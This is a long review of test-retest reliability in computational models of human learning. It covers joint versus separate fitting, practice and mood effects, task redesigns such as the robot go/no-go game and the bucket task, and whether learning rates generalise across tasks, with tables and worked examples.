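A joint model can separate noise within a session from change between sessions, whereas the correlation between separate estimates mixes the two. Rouder and Haaf argued in 2019 for modelling this noise in laboratory tasks. Haines and colleagues argued in 2020 that seemingly unreliable behaviour may look highly reliable with a better model.

Brown, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to planning in *Improving the Reliability of Computational Analyses*. They used the two-step task, in which a first choice leads to one of two second stages. In the version that *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations* describes, the player picks one of two rockets, each of which reaches its usual destination 70 per cent of the time and the other destination 30 per cent. If a rare trip ends in a reward, someone who plans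 ahead will switch to the other rocket, because it usually goes there, while someone who repeats what worked will take the same rocket again.

Schaaf and colleagues cite learning-rate reliabilities from this study that range from −.20 to .95. This wide range is less puzzling given that a single dataset in the worked example can yield both .25 and .69.

Sullivan-Toole and colleagues gave the Iowa gambling task to 50 undergraduates, and 46 repeated it about a month later. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Ten cards from a good deck bring an average net gain of $250 in play money, and ten from a bad deck bring an average net loss of $250. The usual score is the share of cards drawn from good decks.

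The researchers analysed the data in four ways: they used either the usual score or a five-parameter learning model, and fitted the sessions either separately or jointly. The table also includes the results for Mkrtchian and colleagues' bandit task. The last column shows the correlation from separate fits divided by the correlation from joint fits. If the joint model is right, this ratio estimates the reliability of a single session's estimates, meaning the share of their variance that comes from true differences in that session.

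| Study | Measure | Between separate estimates | Inside the joint model (95 per cent interval) | Implied reliability of one session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sullivan-Toole and colleagues | Share of good decks | .37 | .41 (.09 to .69) | .90 |
| | Reward learning rate | .39 | .73 (.44 to .99) | .53 |
| | Punishment learning rate | .36 | .67 (.33 to .99) | .54 |
| | Memory decay | .52 | .78 (.53 to .98) | .67 |
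| | Sensitivity to how often a deck wins | .39 | .64 (.33 to .92) | .61 |
| | Tendency to repeat choices | .65 | .82 (.65 to .97) | .79 |
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | Reward learning rate | .60 | .71 (.53 to .84) | .85 |
| | Punishment learning rate | .64 | .85 (.69 to .95) | .75 |
| | Reward sensitivity | .56 | .68 (.48 to .84) | .82 |
| | Punishment sensitivity | .46 | .64 (.37 to .85) | .72 |

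The two reward learning rates look about equally stable in the joint models, at .73 and .71, but the implied reliability of a single session is .53 in the gambling task and .85 in the bandit task. The bandit task's learning rate would therefore be much more useful to someone who could test each person only once.

The intervals are also wide. In the gambling task, the interval for the punishment learning rate's correlation ran from .33, which would be poor stability, to .99, which would be nearly perfect. In the bandit task, the lapse parameter varied little between people, and the choices contained too little information to estimate its correlation precisely. Even with the sessions pooled, the joint model gave an interval from −.65 to .68.

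Sullivan-Toole and colleagues give good evidence that joint fitting does not automatically inflate reliability. It barely changed the reliability of the usual score, from .37 to .41, and the five parameters ended up with different correlations even though they shared the same priors. Mkrtchian and colleagues also found that reliability hardly changed when they put both sessions under one shared group distribution without estimating a correlation between sessions.

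We would also expect this from a correction for noise. A hundred draws measure how often someone picks good decks fairly precisely, so there is little noise to correct. Estimates of the learning model's five parameters are much noisier because all five have to be estimated from those same draws.

But the reply doesn't show that the task now measures individuals much better. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues describe the joint correlation as stability over time "irrespective of the measure's reliability within each session". Elsewhere they call the resulting measures "far more reliable", but the correlation alone can't support that claim.

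Correlations with outside measures would be better evidence, because more accurate estimates should predict other things more strongly. The correlation between the punishment learning rate and one depression scale rose from .28 with separate fitting to .40 with joint fitting, and the correlation with another scale rose from .26 to .31. These results are encouraging, but they come from 46 people and an exploratory analysis of dozens of correlations.

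The model in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* divides each parameter into a group average, a part specific to the person and a part specific to the session. The paper reports reliabilities between .70 and .99 for a revised version of the task. These figures probably reflect how stable the underlying parameters are more than how precisely one session estimates them, so comparing them with results from studies that fit each session separately could mislead.

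### When joint fitting hardly helps

Schaaf and colleagues also fitted both sessions jointly for their real players, but reliability hardly improved. The table shows consistency ICCs for the model that includes κ.

| Task | Fitting | β | Gain learning rate | Loss learning rate | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | Separate | .47 | .19 | .26 | .15 |
| Bandit | Joint | .43 | .15 | .03 | .18 |
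| Reversal | Separate | .53 | about 0 | .28 | about 0 |
| Reversal | Joint | .59 | about 0 | .37 | about 0 |

Allowing parameters to correlate across sessions improved the model's fit in the bandit task but not in the reversal task. No learning rate reached moderate reliability in either task.

Joint fitting pulls a person's estimates together only as far as the estimated correlation warrants, so we can use this result to estimate the true correlation. If the bandit players' true learning rates had correlated at .5, we would expect a correlation of about .69 between their jointly fitted estimates, based on the worked example. The observed correlation for the gain learning rate was .15, which suggests a true correlation of only about .10, assuming the same amount of noise.

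This agrees with the gap between Schaaf and colleagues' human results and their simulated ceilings. For the loss learning rate in this version of the bandit model, separate fits gave a retest correlation of .27 against a ceiling of .83, which implies a true correlation of about .33. The joint fit suggests a lower value, but a sample of 69 people is too small to show which estimate is closer. Either way, ordinary measurement noise doesn't seem to explain most of the instability.

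However, a joint model removes only as much noise as it predicts. In the worked example, the error variance was 1. If the model had estimated the error variance at 0.6, it would have given a true variance of 1.4 and a correlation of .5/1.4, or .36. If it had estimated the error variance at 1.4, the correlation would have been .83. When players' choices depart from the model, their parameter estimates may be noisier than it predicts, and it would then attribute some of that noise to change in the person. The low correlations here therefore don't prove that people changed.

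### What one session reveals about one person

A joint model can estimate the correlation between sessions precisely even when each person's score is imprecise, because the errors average out over many people. With 10,000 players, it could estimate the correlation almost exactly while each player's learning rate remained very uncertain.

Suppose the true values never change, so their correlation across sessions is 1, and the error variance is again 1. A researcher who knows the group's distribution can place a person's value within about 2 standard deviations of the average with 95 per cent confidence before any testing. After one session, the 95 per cent range still extends about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the person's estimate. If the researcher ranks two random people by their estimates, the order will be right 75 per cent of the time.

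If the true correlation is .5, predicting someone's value in another session is harder still. Ranking two people by their first-session estimates would match the order of their true second-session values only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This may help explain why people's own parameters did not predict significantly better than the group average in Mkrtchian and colleagues' test, even though the joint correlations for the learning rates were .71 and .85.

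Joint fitting also needs a second session, and many uses of these parameters involve only one. Four students in Sullivan-Toole and colleagues' study never returned, but the joint model still gave each of them second-session parameters, based on their first session and on the group. In the worked example, a second-session parameter predicted this way would differ from the group average by half as much as the person's first-session estimate, in the same direction. Among people who missed the second session, the two sets of estimates would therefore correlate perfectly, even though these people had no second-session data.

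Waltmann and colleagues think one run of the reversal task may contain too few trials for reliable estimates in studies that test people only once. More trials would help. In the worked example, getting about four times as much information from one session would cut the error variance to 0.25. If people never change, the chance of ranking two of them correctly would then rise from 75 to 85 per cent.

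## What changes between sessions: practice, mood and the design of the task

A longer session gives a better estimate of how someone learns that day, but it won't make estimates more consistent across sessions if the person learns differently next time. Two sessions are rarely enough to tell real change from measurement noise, let alone show whether practice or mood caused it. With many sessions, researchers can look for patterns, such as steady improvement from week to week or noisier choices on days when a person's mood is low.

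### Twelve weeks of the same tasks

In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, Schurr, Reznik and colleagues followed 90 people who completed seven online tasks each week for 12 weeks. Two of the tasks involve learning from outcomes, and the other five measure perception, memory, or preferences about risk and delay.

In the go/no-go task, one of the learning tasks, an image appears and the player either presses a key ("go") or holds back ("no-go"). Each block has four images, and the player learns the right response to each by trial and error. Two images can bring a win and two can bring a loss. In each pair, the right response is to press for one image and hold back for the other. The right response brings the better outcome 80 per cent of the time.

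People tend to press when they could win and hold back when they could lose, even when that is the wrong response. The model includes this tendency as a "Pavlovian bias". Its other parameters are a learning rate, a general bias towards pressing, a lapse rate (the share of random responses), and two outcome sensitivities, one for wins and losses and one for neutral outcomes.

The second learning task is a bandit task with 30 short games of ten choices each. Some machines always pay the same amount and others pay varying amounts. Here the parameters describe how people choose, as weights on the difference in value between the two machines, the difference in how uncertain the player is about each, and the total uncertainty.

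The table gives the agreement ICCs. The last column gives each clear effect's share of the parameter's change over time, on a scale explained below.

| Task | Parameter | ICC | Clear practice or mood effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go/no-go | Sensitivity to wins and losses | .99 | Practice .51 |
| Go/no-go | Learning rate | .90 | None |
| Go/no-go | Bias towards pressing | .66 | None |
| Go/no-go | Sensitivity to neutral outcomes | .65 | Practice .52 |
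| Go/no-go | Pavlovian bias | .48 | Practice .23 |
| Go/no-go | Lapse rate | .45 | Mood .14 |
| Bandit | Weight on total uncertainty | .62 | Practice .48 |
| Bandit | Weight on relative uncertainty | .61 | Practice .29, mood .06 |
| Bandit | Weight on value difference | .49 | Practice .43 |

The go/no-go figures exclude the 24 people, out of 90, who responded correctly less than 55 per cent of the time. Preferences were very stable in the tasks with nothing to learn, with an ICC of .95 for attitude to risk and .93 for discount rate, which is how steeply money loses value when people have to wait for it. Each of these estimates came from no more than 30 choices a week.

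### Why the figures are so high

A learning rate with an ICC of .90 looks far more stable than those in most two-session studies. Much of the difference probably comes from pooling, because the main model gives each person their own average and pulls each week's estimate towards it.

Schurr and colleagues tested this by refitting the data with a model that treats all sessions as separate draws from one group, regardless of who produced them. Every ICC fell, and most dropped below .5.

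The effect can be large. Suppose the variance is 1 between people, 0.25 from real change between weeks, and 1 from measurement noise. Perfect measurement would give an ICC of .80. Estimates that ignore who produced each session would give .44, and estimates that also use the person's other 11 sessions would give about .95.

Schurr and colleagues also simulated people whose parameters never changed. With the main model, the ICCs for these simulated people were nearly perfect. The researchers concluded that the lower ICCs in real people came from true change, not from poor task design or too few trials.

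The first half of that conclusion is reasonable. The real players' estimates varied from week to week, so something about their behaviour changed by more than the model's noise would produce. That change could still be a shift in strategy that the model describes badly.

The second half is weaker because, as with joint fits to two sessions, the ceiling would be near-perfect even if each session measured people poorly. In the example above, setting the real change to zero raises the pooled ICC from .95 to 1, but would raise the unpooled ICC only to .50. The simulation therefore can't show that one week's choices are enough to measure someone.

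Pooling also makes it hard to compare the parameters with simpler scores. In every task, at least some parameters had higher ICCs than accuracy and average reaction time, whose ICCs mostly fell between .5 and .75. But the parameter estimates drew on data from the person's other sessions, and the simple scores apparently did not.

### Splitting change into practice, mood and noise

To find out what was changing, Schurr and colleagues fitted a second model with a term for each possible source:

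Value in week t = baseline + P(1 − t^(−b)) + V × valence + A × arousal + noise

P is the most that practice can change the parameter, and b sets how quickly the change levels off. The practice term follows the power law that psychologists have long used to describe practice, and it is zero in week 1. If b is 1, half of the total change has happened by week 2, three-quarters by week 4 and 92 per cent by week 12.

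Valence and arousal come from a 36-question survey that people answered at the start of each day's session. Valence runs from negative to positive feelings, and arousal from calm to excited. The researchers scaled both scores within each person, so the model compares each person's good days with their own bad days.

They then calculated the standard deviation of each term over the 12 weeks and divided it by the sum of the standard deviations of all the terms. The table shows these shares. Practice accounted for about half of the total for the two outcome sensitivities. Noise had the largest share for the other four go/no-go parameters, including the learning rate.

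Practice affected nearly every parameter across the seven tasks, and the effects remained when the researchers left out the first week. In the bandit task, the two uncertainty weights jumped between the first and second sessions and then fluctuated, while the weight on value rose gradually. When people chose between money now and more money later, their β rose with practice, meaning their choices became more consistent even though the task had no right answers.

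The practice term would also capture any other steady trend over the three months, including growing boredom or a change in how seriously people took the study. Everyone repeated the tasks weekly, so there was no comparison group with the same time gap but less practice.

### Does hidden structure explain the unreliability?

Schurr and colleagues argue that apparent unreliability "may reflect previously unmeasured structure". Looking at the parameters that were unreliable helps to test this claim.

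Sensitivity to wins and losses hardly changed between sessions (ICC = .99), and practice was the main source of the change there was. The lapse rate had the lowest ICC in the task, .45. Mood contributed .14 of the change in lapse rate when the sources are compared by standard deviation. Compared by variance, its share would be between 3 and 7 per cent, assuming that the sources vary independently. Removing the effect of mood would raise the ICC to no more than about .47.

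The claim has more support in the bandit task. Practice contributed .43 of the change in the weight on value difference. If nearly all the rest was noise, practice accounted for a bit over a third of the variance within people, and removing its effect would raise the ICC from .49 to about .60. This estimate is rough because the ICC and the shares come from different models, but a gain of that size would be worthwhile.

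There is little support for the claim in the case of the learning rate. Its estimates changed between sessions, but the change was mostly noise, with no clear effect of practice or mood, so the study doesn't show what caused it.

"Noise" in this model is any change the other terms don't predict, and some of it may be real change. The survey asked about the day, not about how people felt during the task. The model also assumes a good mood shifts a parameter in the same direction for everyone. If happiness makes some players more careful and others more careless, the two effects would cancel out and be counted as noise. Schurr and colleagues acknowledge both limits and describe the remaining fluctuations as truly unreliable, in the sense that nobody yet knows how to capture them.

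If people change slowly, their results in neighbouring weeks should be more alike than results ten weeks apart, even after removing the practice curve. Measurement noise wouldn't produce that pattern. The model treats the leftover variation as unrelated from one week to the next, so it would not detect a slow drift. The data are public, so another team could look for one.

Karvelis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their advice-taking game. Measurement noise reduced reliability substantially, and practice reduced it less. Much of the variation within people remained unexplained, and they suggest it may come from temporary states.

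### Mood and learning from losses

The evidence that mood is one of those states is weak. In the 12-week study, better moods were associated with noisier choices between money now and money later, but with fewer lapses in the go/no-go task. In the bandit task, they were associated with less interest in the machine the player knew less about.

Only the first of these effects is well supported. The other two had a 97 and 98 per cent probability of being in the stated direction, but the study estimated 38 mood effects, two for each of 19 parameters. If none of them were real, about two would still reach 97 per cent in one direction or the other by chance.

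Schaaf and colleagues also looked for mood effects in their bandit and reversal tasks. After playing, people rated how strongly they agreed that they felt tired, happy, hungry, stressed, awake, worried, bored and relaxed. The researchers combined the answers into three scores for stress, wakefulness and happiness, and tested whether these predicted the two learning rates.

| Effect on the loss learning rate in the bandit task | Maximum likelihood | MAP | Hierarchical Bayesian |
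| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stress | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.16 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.07) |
| Happiness | −0.16 (0.11) | −0.17 (0.07) | −0.19 (0.08) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. The four effects from MAP and hierarchical fitting were statistically significant. Stressed players seemed to learn faster from losses and happy players more slowly. Wakefulness had no significant effect, and nothing predicted the gain learning rate.

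These effects are small. If the regression coefficient of 0.19 is a change in log(α/(1 − α)), as is usual, a one-point rise in stress would raise a loss learning rate from .25 to about .29. The rates had a standard deviation of about .16 between people, so if stress scores have a standard deviation of about 1, stress would account for roughly 5 per cent of the variance in the rates. That is far too little to explain the loss learning rate's low ICC of .22.

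The analysis also mixes changes within people with differences between people. A link between stress and learning could mean that people learn faster from losses on stressful days, or that people who are usually stressed learn faster from losses on all days. Only the first would make the parameter unstable. The mood ratings had ICCs between .37 and .77 over the five weeks, so a good part of the variation was between people.

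The result did not replicate in the reversal task, where the researchers found no significant effects. Under hierarchical fitting, the estimated association between stress and the loss learning rate was −0.13, which is in the opposite direction. The printed standard error of 0.04 would make this estimate significant, but the table doesn't mark it as significant, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

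Schaaf and colleagues conclude that factors unrelated to the task can explain part of the change in learning parameters. But they tested 12 effects for each fitting method and found at most two significant, so it seems safer to treat this as a possibility that needs further testing.

### How stable is a person's response to events?

To correct a learning rate for mood, researchers would need a good measure of mood and of how it responds to wins and losses. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, tested whether these responses are stable. They recruited 163 healthy adults in Paris and tested them twice, two weeks apart.

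People played a lottery, answered general-knowledge questions or solved puzzles, and most did two of the three tasks. They rated their mood on every trial. In the puzzle task, every answer offered was defensible, so the researchers could fix the order of good and bad feedback in advance while players believed they had earned it.

The best-fitting model works like a learning model whose output is mood:

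Mood = baseline + sensitivity × (sum of past feedback, with each outcome weighted by γ^k) + drift over time

Here k is the number of trials since the outcome, and γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Older outcomes lose influence as they do in the basic learning model, with γ in place of 1 − α. The average γ in the quiz was .78, which corresponds to a learning rate of .22. Another parameter, δ, lets mood affect how the next outcome feels, so a win feels better to someone already cheerful.

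| Retest correlation over two weeks | Lottery | Quiz | Puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline mood | not significant | .59 | .46 |
| Sensitivity to feedback | .49 | .57 | .62 |
| Forgetting factor (γ) | not significant | .22 | .21 |
| Effect of mood on feedback (δ) | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Average mood rating, without a model | .55 | .74 | .72 |
| Correlation between feedback and mood, without a model | .40 | .56 | .69 |

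The size of feedback's effect on people's mood was moderately stable, but the speed at which the effect faded, the closest thing here to a learning rate, was not. The simple scores were about as stable as the model's best parameters or more stable, as in several of the bandit studies.

Poor measurement could explain the result for γ. In simulations with a realistic amount of noise in the ratings, the recovery correlation for γ ranged from .51 to .94 depending on the model, including whether it contained δ. If the correlation was close to .51 in the chosen model, the retest correlation would be only about .26 (.51 squared) even if no one's γ changed, unless the estimation errors repeated across sessions. The recovery correlation for δ was below .40.

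Carrillo and colleagues also used the puzzle task to test whether luck in the order of outcomes had made people look unstable. Half the players saw the same order in both sessions, and the other half saw different orders. Sensitivity to feedback correlated .77 between sessions in the first group and .59 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The order of outcomes may have a small effect, but it can't be the main reason people looked unstable.

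These tasks moved mood only slightly. The average correlation between mood and the last three outcomes was .08 in the lottery, .21 in the quiz and .24 in the puzzles. For nearly half of the lottery players in the analysis, the full model described mood no better than a straight line over time. Carrillo and colleagues also had no clinical questionnaires to show whether people's general mood had shifted over the two weeks. A researcher could use baseline mood or sensitivity to feedback as a rough correction, but finer details of mood responses are at least as hard to measure as learning rates.

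### A task that players can't outsmart

Practice is easier to deal with than mood because researchers control the task. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* describes two experiments with a go/no-go game in which players decide which robots on a conveyor belt need repair.

In Experiment 1, 103 people played the game and then repeated it after 3, 14 and 28 days. They saw each of eight robots 30 times. Their accuracy was 85 per cent on the first day and close to perfect in later sessions. Average outcome sensitivity nearly tripled within three days. Self-reported mood and anxiety stayed about the same, which suggests that practice caused the changes.

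The players had probably found a shortcut. Each block contained one robot of each type, so for every winning robot that needed repair there was another that didn't. Once a player knew the answer for one, they could work out the other without feedback. Several players said they might have done this, and responses also became faster across sessions.

Experiment 2, with 110 new players, removed the shortcut. Players now saw 24 robots, each for only 8, 10 or 12 trials, and a batch of four robots no longer had to include one of each type. Players therefore couldn't use what they knew about one robot to predict the next. Because the runs were shorter, more of the 240 trials also fell early in learning, before players had settled on an answer.

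The table gives the average correlations between sessions. The approach bias is the pull towards pressing when a win is possible, and the avoidance bias is the corresponding parameter when a loss is possible.

| Parameter | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward sensitivity | .90 | .98 |
| Punishment sensitivity | .97 | .95 |
| Reward learning rate | .40 | .85 |
| Punishment learning rate | .71 | .73 |
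| Approach bias | .40 | .71 |
| Avoidance bias | .47 | .69 |

In Experiment 1, the reward learning rate and the two biases were the least reliable parameters, with reliabilities as low as .38. The sensitivities changed most between sessions, but they rose in nearly everyone and people stayed in almost the same order.

A likely reason is that near-perfect players make almost the same choices. Suppose two players have learning rates of 0.3 and 0.5, both start with an expected value of 0.5 for each response, and the better outcome counts as 1. With a sensitivity of 10 and no biases or lapses, the first player would repeat a successful first response 82 per cent of the time and the second 92 per cent. With a sensitivity of 30, the figures would be 98.9 and 99.9 per cent, and it would take very many trials to tell the players apart. Practice can therefore make a learning rate hard to measure even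 if the rate hasn't changed.

The redesign made the game harder. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower than in Experiment 1, and most players scored above chance but below perfect in every session. The reliability of the reward learning rate improved most, from .40 to .85.

In both experiments, the researchers pooled each person's sessions in the same model, so pooling alone can't easily explain such a large gain. It's harder to say which change produced it, because they also altered the colours, the symbols on the robots and the time allowed for a response, and tested different people in each experiment.

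Practice effects persisted. Sensitivities still rose across sessions, though by much less, and the learning rates shifted. Players also found the new version more demanding, and it may be too hard for children or some patients.

The researchers suggest running a practice session before the first real one, since most of the change in Experiment 1 happened between the first two sessions. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it may not be enough for every task. Schurr and colleagues changed the images in their go/no-go task every week and still saw improvement well after the first few sessions.

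### Asking people what they expect

A more radical redesign drops the choice between options. *Consistency within change* (Loosen, Seow and Hauser, 2024) used a game in which a particle flies from the centre of a circle to its edge, and the player places a bucket on the edge to catch it. The landing points scatter around one spot, which jumps elsewhere about 24 times in 200 trials.

The bucket's position shows what the player expects, so a researcher can calculate the learning rate on each trial:

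Learning rate = (next bucket position − current bucket position) / (landing position − current bucket position)

The denominator is the prediction error. If the bucket is at 100 degrees, the particle lands at 140 and the player moves the bucket to 120, the learning rate is 20/40, or .5.

This calculation avoids the trade-off between learning rate and choice noise because the researcher sees the expectations directly, with no choice rule or β to estimate. Each trial also gives much more information because it records a position on a circle instead of a choice between two options.

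The formula divides by the prediction error, so a slip of the player's hand distorts the learning rate more when the error is small. A slip of 4 degrees changes the learning rate by .1 when the error is 40 degrees and by .5 when it is 8 degrees. Loosen and colleagues therefore used each person's median, which a few extreme values hardly affect.

They tested people in Britain twice, on average 81 days apart, and had usable data from 219 in the second session. Schaaf and colleagues put the reliability of these learning rates at .74 to .82. The rates were mostly stable for trials before and after a jump, but less so for the jump itself. There are few jump trials, and nearly everyone should move the bucket most of the way on them, so people would differ little.

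This result makes it harder to attribute the poor reliability of bandit learning rates to changes in how people learn. The gap between sessions was more than twice the five weeks in Schaaf and colleagues' study, and it fell in the spring and summer of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people's lives and moods were unsettled. If learning in general drifted that much, the drift should have shown up in the bucket game. Alternatively, tracking a position and learning which option gives more reward may be different abilities, and only the second may drift.

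### Many short sessions on a phone

Researchers can also accept that a single session is unreliable and collect many. Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, built an app in which players fight a virus by choosing between two medicines. The chance that each medicine works drifts over time, and the app shows how many people each would cure. A run has 150 choices, and players could complete up to 31 runs, at least two hours apart.

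The model has separate learning rates for wins and losses, and a reward sensitivity in place of β. A fourth parameter sets how much weight the player gives the learned chance of success relative to the number of people on display. The researchers fitted each run separately by maximum likelihood.

Across 9,729 runs from 384 players, the ICCs for the learning parameters ranged from .22 to .53. These are close to the ICCs Schurr and colleagues found when their model did not include which person had produced each session, and far below their main ICCs.

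Before each run, players also rated states such as hunger, alertness, happiness and stress. Their ratings of psychological state had ICCs similar to those of the learning parameters. Happiness should vary from day to day, so a learning rate that is no more stable than happiness doesn't look much like a trait. But a learning rate fitted to 150 choices by maximum likelihood could have a low ICC from noise alone, whereas the ratings may change because players' feelings do.

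If the variation is independent from run to run, averaging several runs cancels much of it, whether it comes from noise or from passing states.

| Runs averaged | Reliability if one run has an ICC of .22 | Reliability if one run has an ICC of .53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .22 | .53 |
| 4 | .53 | .82 |
| 10 | .74 | .92 |
| 15 | .81 | .94 |
| 31 | .90 | .97 |

For the least stable parameter, reaching a reliability of .80 would take about 15 runs, or 2,250 choices, which is a lot to ask of participants. Of the 648 people who downloaded and played the game, 235 finished all 31 runs, even though the app rewarded them with new viruses and better laboratory equipment. People who keep going that long may also differ from those who stop earlier.

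Averaging would not remove errors that repeat from run to run. It would also hide the fluctuations that interest a clinician trying to predict an episode of binge eating, and such prediction was one reason for building the app. The average would still be a good estimate of how a person usually plays this particular game.

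## Whether estimates carry over from one task to another

Researchers give the same people several learning tasks to test whether they learn at a similar speed in each. An estimate from one task can't show this, however precise it is.

### Three tasks in one visit

Eckstein and colleagues gave three learning tasks to 291 people aged 8 to 30, in a single visit of one to two hours. They had planned to combine the tasks to study how learning develops in adolescence. The tasks produced contradictory results, so the researchers studied the contradictions instead. Their comparisons between tasks include only the 247 people with usable data from all three.

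In the butterfly task, the player sees one of four butterflies and guesses which of two flowers it prefers. The preferred flower wins a point 70 per cent of the time and the other flower 30 per cent (an appendix gives 80 and 20 per cent). The butterflies' preferences never change, and each butterfly appears 30 times.

In the box task, the player looks for gold coins in two boxes. One box holds a coin 75 per cent of the time and the other never does. Several times in 120 trials, once the player has worked out which is which, the boxes swap roles without warning. Finding a coin proves that the player chose the right box, but finding nothing doesn't prove the choice was wrong, because the right box is empty 25 per cent of the time.

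In the key task, the player learns which of three keys goes with each picture. The feedback is always correct. Some blocks have two pictures, which are easy to hold in mind, and others have up to five.

For each task, the researchers compared six or seven models and used the one that described people's behaviour best.

| Task | Learning rates in the model | Choice noise | Other parts of the model |
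| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butterflies | One for wins; zero for misses | β | Forgetting |
| Boxes | One for wins, one for misses; both boxes update | β | Tendency to repeat choices |
| Keys | One for wins, one for misses | Share of random choices | A separate working memory with limited capacity |

### The same people, very different learning rates

The next table gives the average estimates, with standard deviations between people in brackets.

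| Parameter | Butterflies | Boxes | Keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate after wins | .22 (.09) | .77 (.11) | .07 (.18) |
| Learning rate after misses | zero by assumption | .62 (.14) | .03 (.13) |
| Forgetting | .06 (.03) | not in the model | .19 (.17) |

All of these parameters varied more between tasks than between people. For the learning rate after wins, the three task averages have a standard deviation of .30, larger than the spread between people within any one task. A player with an average learning rate in the butterfly task would be five standard deviations below the average in the box task. Using a learning rate fitted in one of these two tasks as an estimate for the other would therefore be badly wrong for almost everyone.

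Eckstein and colleagues point out that the differences match what the tasks require. The box task keeps changing, so players need to learn quickly, and their learning rates were highest there.

This explanation fits the key task less well. Its feedback is perfectly reliable, so a single outcome is enough to learn from and the ideal learning rate would be 1, but the estimate was .07, the lowest of the three. This is probably because the model for this task has two learning processes. One is a working memory that stores the latest outcome perfectly but soon loses it. It accounts for most of the fast learning, so the learning rate describes the other, slower process. Without the working memory, the model would presumably have given a much higher learning rate for the same choices.

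The learning rate also means different things in the two tasks. In the butterfly task's model, misses have no effect, so a flower's value can only rise while its butterfly is on screen, and the learning rate describes how quickly that value climbs towards the maximum. In the box task, the learning rate describes how quickly the player follows a value that goes up and down.

Reviewers asked whether the results would change if every model contained the same parameters. Eckstein and colleagues replied that this isn't feasible. A model simple enough for all three tasks would describe some of them badly, which would bias its estimates. A model with every parameter would need information that some of the tasks don't provide. The box task, for example, doesn't tax memory, so researchers can't use it to estimate a player's memory capacity. The study therefore shows how well estimates carry over when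 researchers follow current practice, but it can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

### Do people keep their order?

Even so, players could rank in the same order on a parameter from task to task. To test this, Eckstein and colleagues put each parameter on a common scale within each task and used it to predict the same parameter in another task. They controlled for age, because age differences alone might otherwise make players look consistent. The resulting coefficient would be 1 if everyone kept their relative position and 0 if one task's estimates did not help predict the other's.

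| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and keys | Boxes and keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice noise | .28 | .19 | .04 |
| Learning rate after wins | .13 | .23 | −.07 |
| Learning rate after misses | – | – | −.12 |
| Forgetting | – | .10 | – |

Only the first two figures for choice noise and the first two for the learning rate after wins were statistically significant, and they are small. If we treat them as correlations, a coefficient of .28 means that two players picked at random would keep their order from one task to the other 59 per cent of the time, and .13 means they would do so 54 per cent of the time.

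Eckstein and colleagues write in their abstract that learning rates "did not show evidence of generalization", but their results are more favourable. The learning rate after wins carried over modestly between the butterfly task and each of the others, about as well as choice noise did. In the discussion, they mention "some convincing patterns of generalization" for this parameter. They reworked the paper after reviewers asked for a more balanced abstract, but the abstract's summary of learning rates is still more negative than the results.

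Estimates from the box task and the key task did not predict each other at all. These two tasks have the least in common, which suggests that parameters carry over only between similar tasks. Timing could also have contributed. Everyone did the key task first, then the butterfly task, then the box task, so these two tasks were the furthest apart. If a player was tired or distracted for part of the visit, their estimates would be more similar between neighbouring tasks than between distant ones.

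### How high could the figures have been?

Noisy estimates would lower these coefficients even if people learned the same way in every task. To find how high the coefficients could get despite this noise, Eckstein and colleagues simulated players whose parameter values suited each task but stayed equally far above or below average in all three. They then fitted the same models to these players' choices and correlated the estimates between tasks.

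The simulated players' estimates correlated above .5 in at least some comparisons, higher than any correlation in the human data. The human correlations were significantly below the ceiling in all but two cases, which were the learning rate after wins between butterflies and boxes, and choice noise between butterflies and keys.

Eckstein and colleagues count these two exceptions as cases where the parameters generalised as well as the method could show. But the coefficients for the exceptions, .13 and .19, are lower than the .23 and .28 for the same parameters in comparisons that fell short of the method's ceiling. The ceiling for the exceptions must therefore have been low or very uncertain, so these results probably reflect the limits of the method more than the consistency of the players.

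The ceiling also means that the small coefficients partly reflect noise. If the ceiling for the learning rate after wins were .5, the observed correlation of .23 between butterflies and keys would imply a true correlation of about .46. That would be moderate, but still too weak to predict one person's learning rate with much confidence.

The researchers set each simulated player's position by averaging real people's scores across tasks. Averages of weakly related scores vary less than the scores themselves, so the simulation's ceiling was probably too low unless the researchers corrected for this. However, the simulated players followed the models exactly, unlike real players, which would make the ceiling too high.

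### Why a good learner changes speed

A person who learns sensibly should have different learning rates in different tasks. If an option's odds change often, old outcomes soon become useless, so recent ones should get more weight. If the odds are steady but the outcomes are noisy, it is best to average over many outcomes by using a low learning rate.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an option's average payoff drifts up or down at random between trials, and each payoff also contains some random noise. Let d be the variance of the drift per trial divided by the variance of the noise. The constant learning rate that tracks the average most accurately is

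α = (√(d² + 4d) − d) / 2

It is a standard result that the best learning rate for tracking a moving quantity from noisy observations depends on the ratio of drift to noise (d). The best rate is .10 when the noise is a hundred times the drift (d = 0.01) and .62 when the two are equal (d = 1).

The table also includes three imaginary players. Anna and Ben follow the formula, but Anna believes that d is twice its real value and Ben believes that it is half. Cara always uses a learning rate of .30.

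| d | Best learning rate | Anna | Ben | Cara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | .10 | .13 | .07 | .30 |
| 0.1 | .27 | .36 | .20 | .30 |
| 1 | .62 | .73 | .50 | .30 |

Anna's and Ben's learning rates change a lot from task to task, but Anna always learns faster than Ben. Cara is the fastest of the three when payoffs are steady and the slowest when they drift a lot. Across the three players, the learning rates in the first and last rows correlate at about −.7, even though each player follows the same rule in every task.

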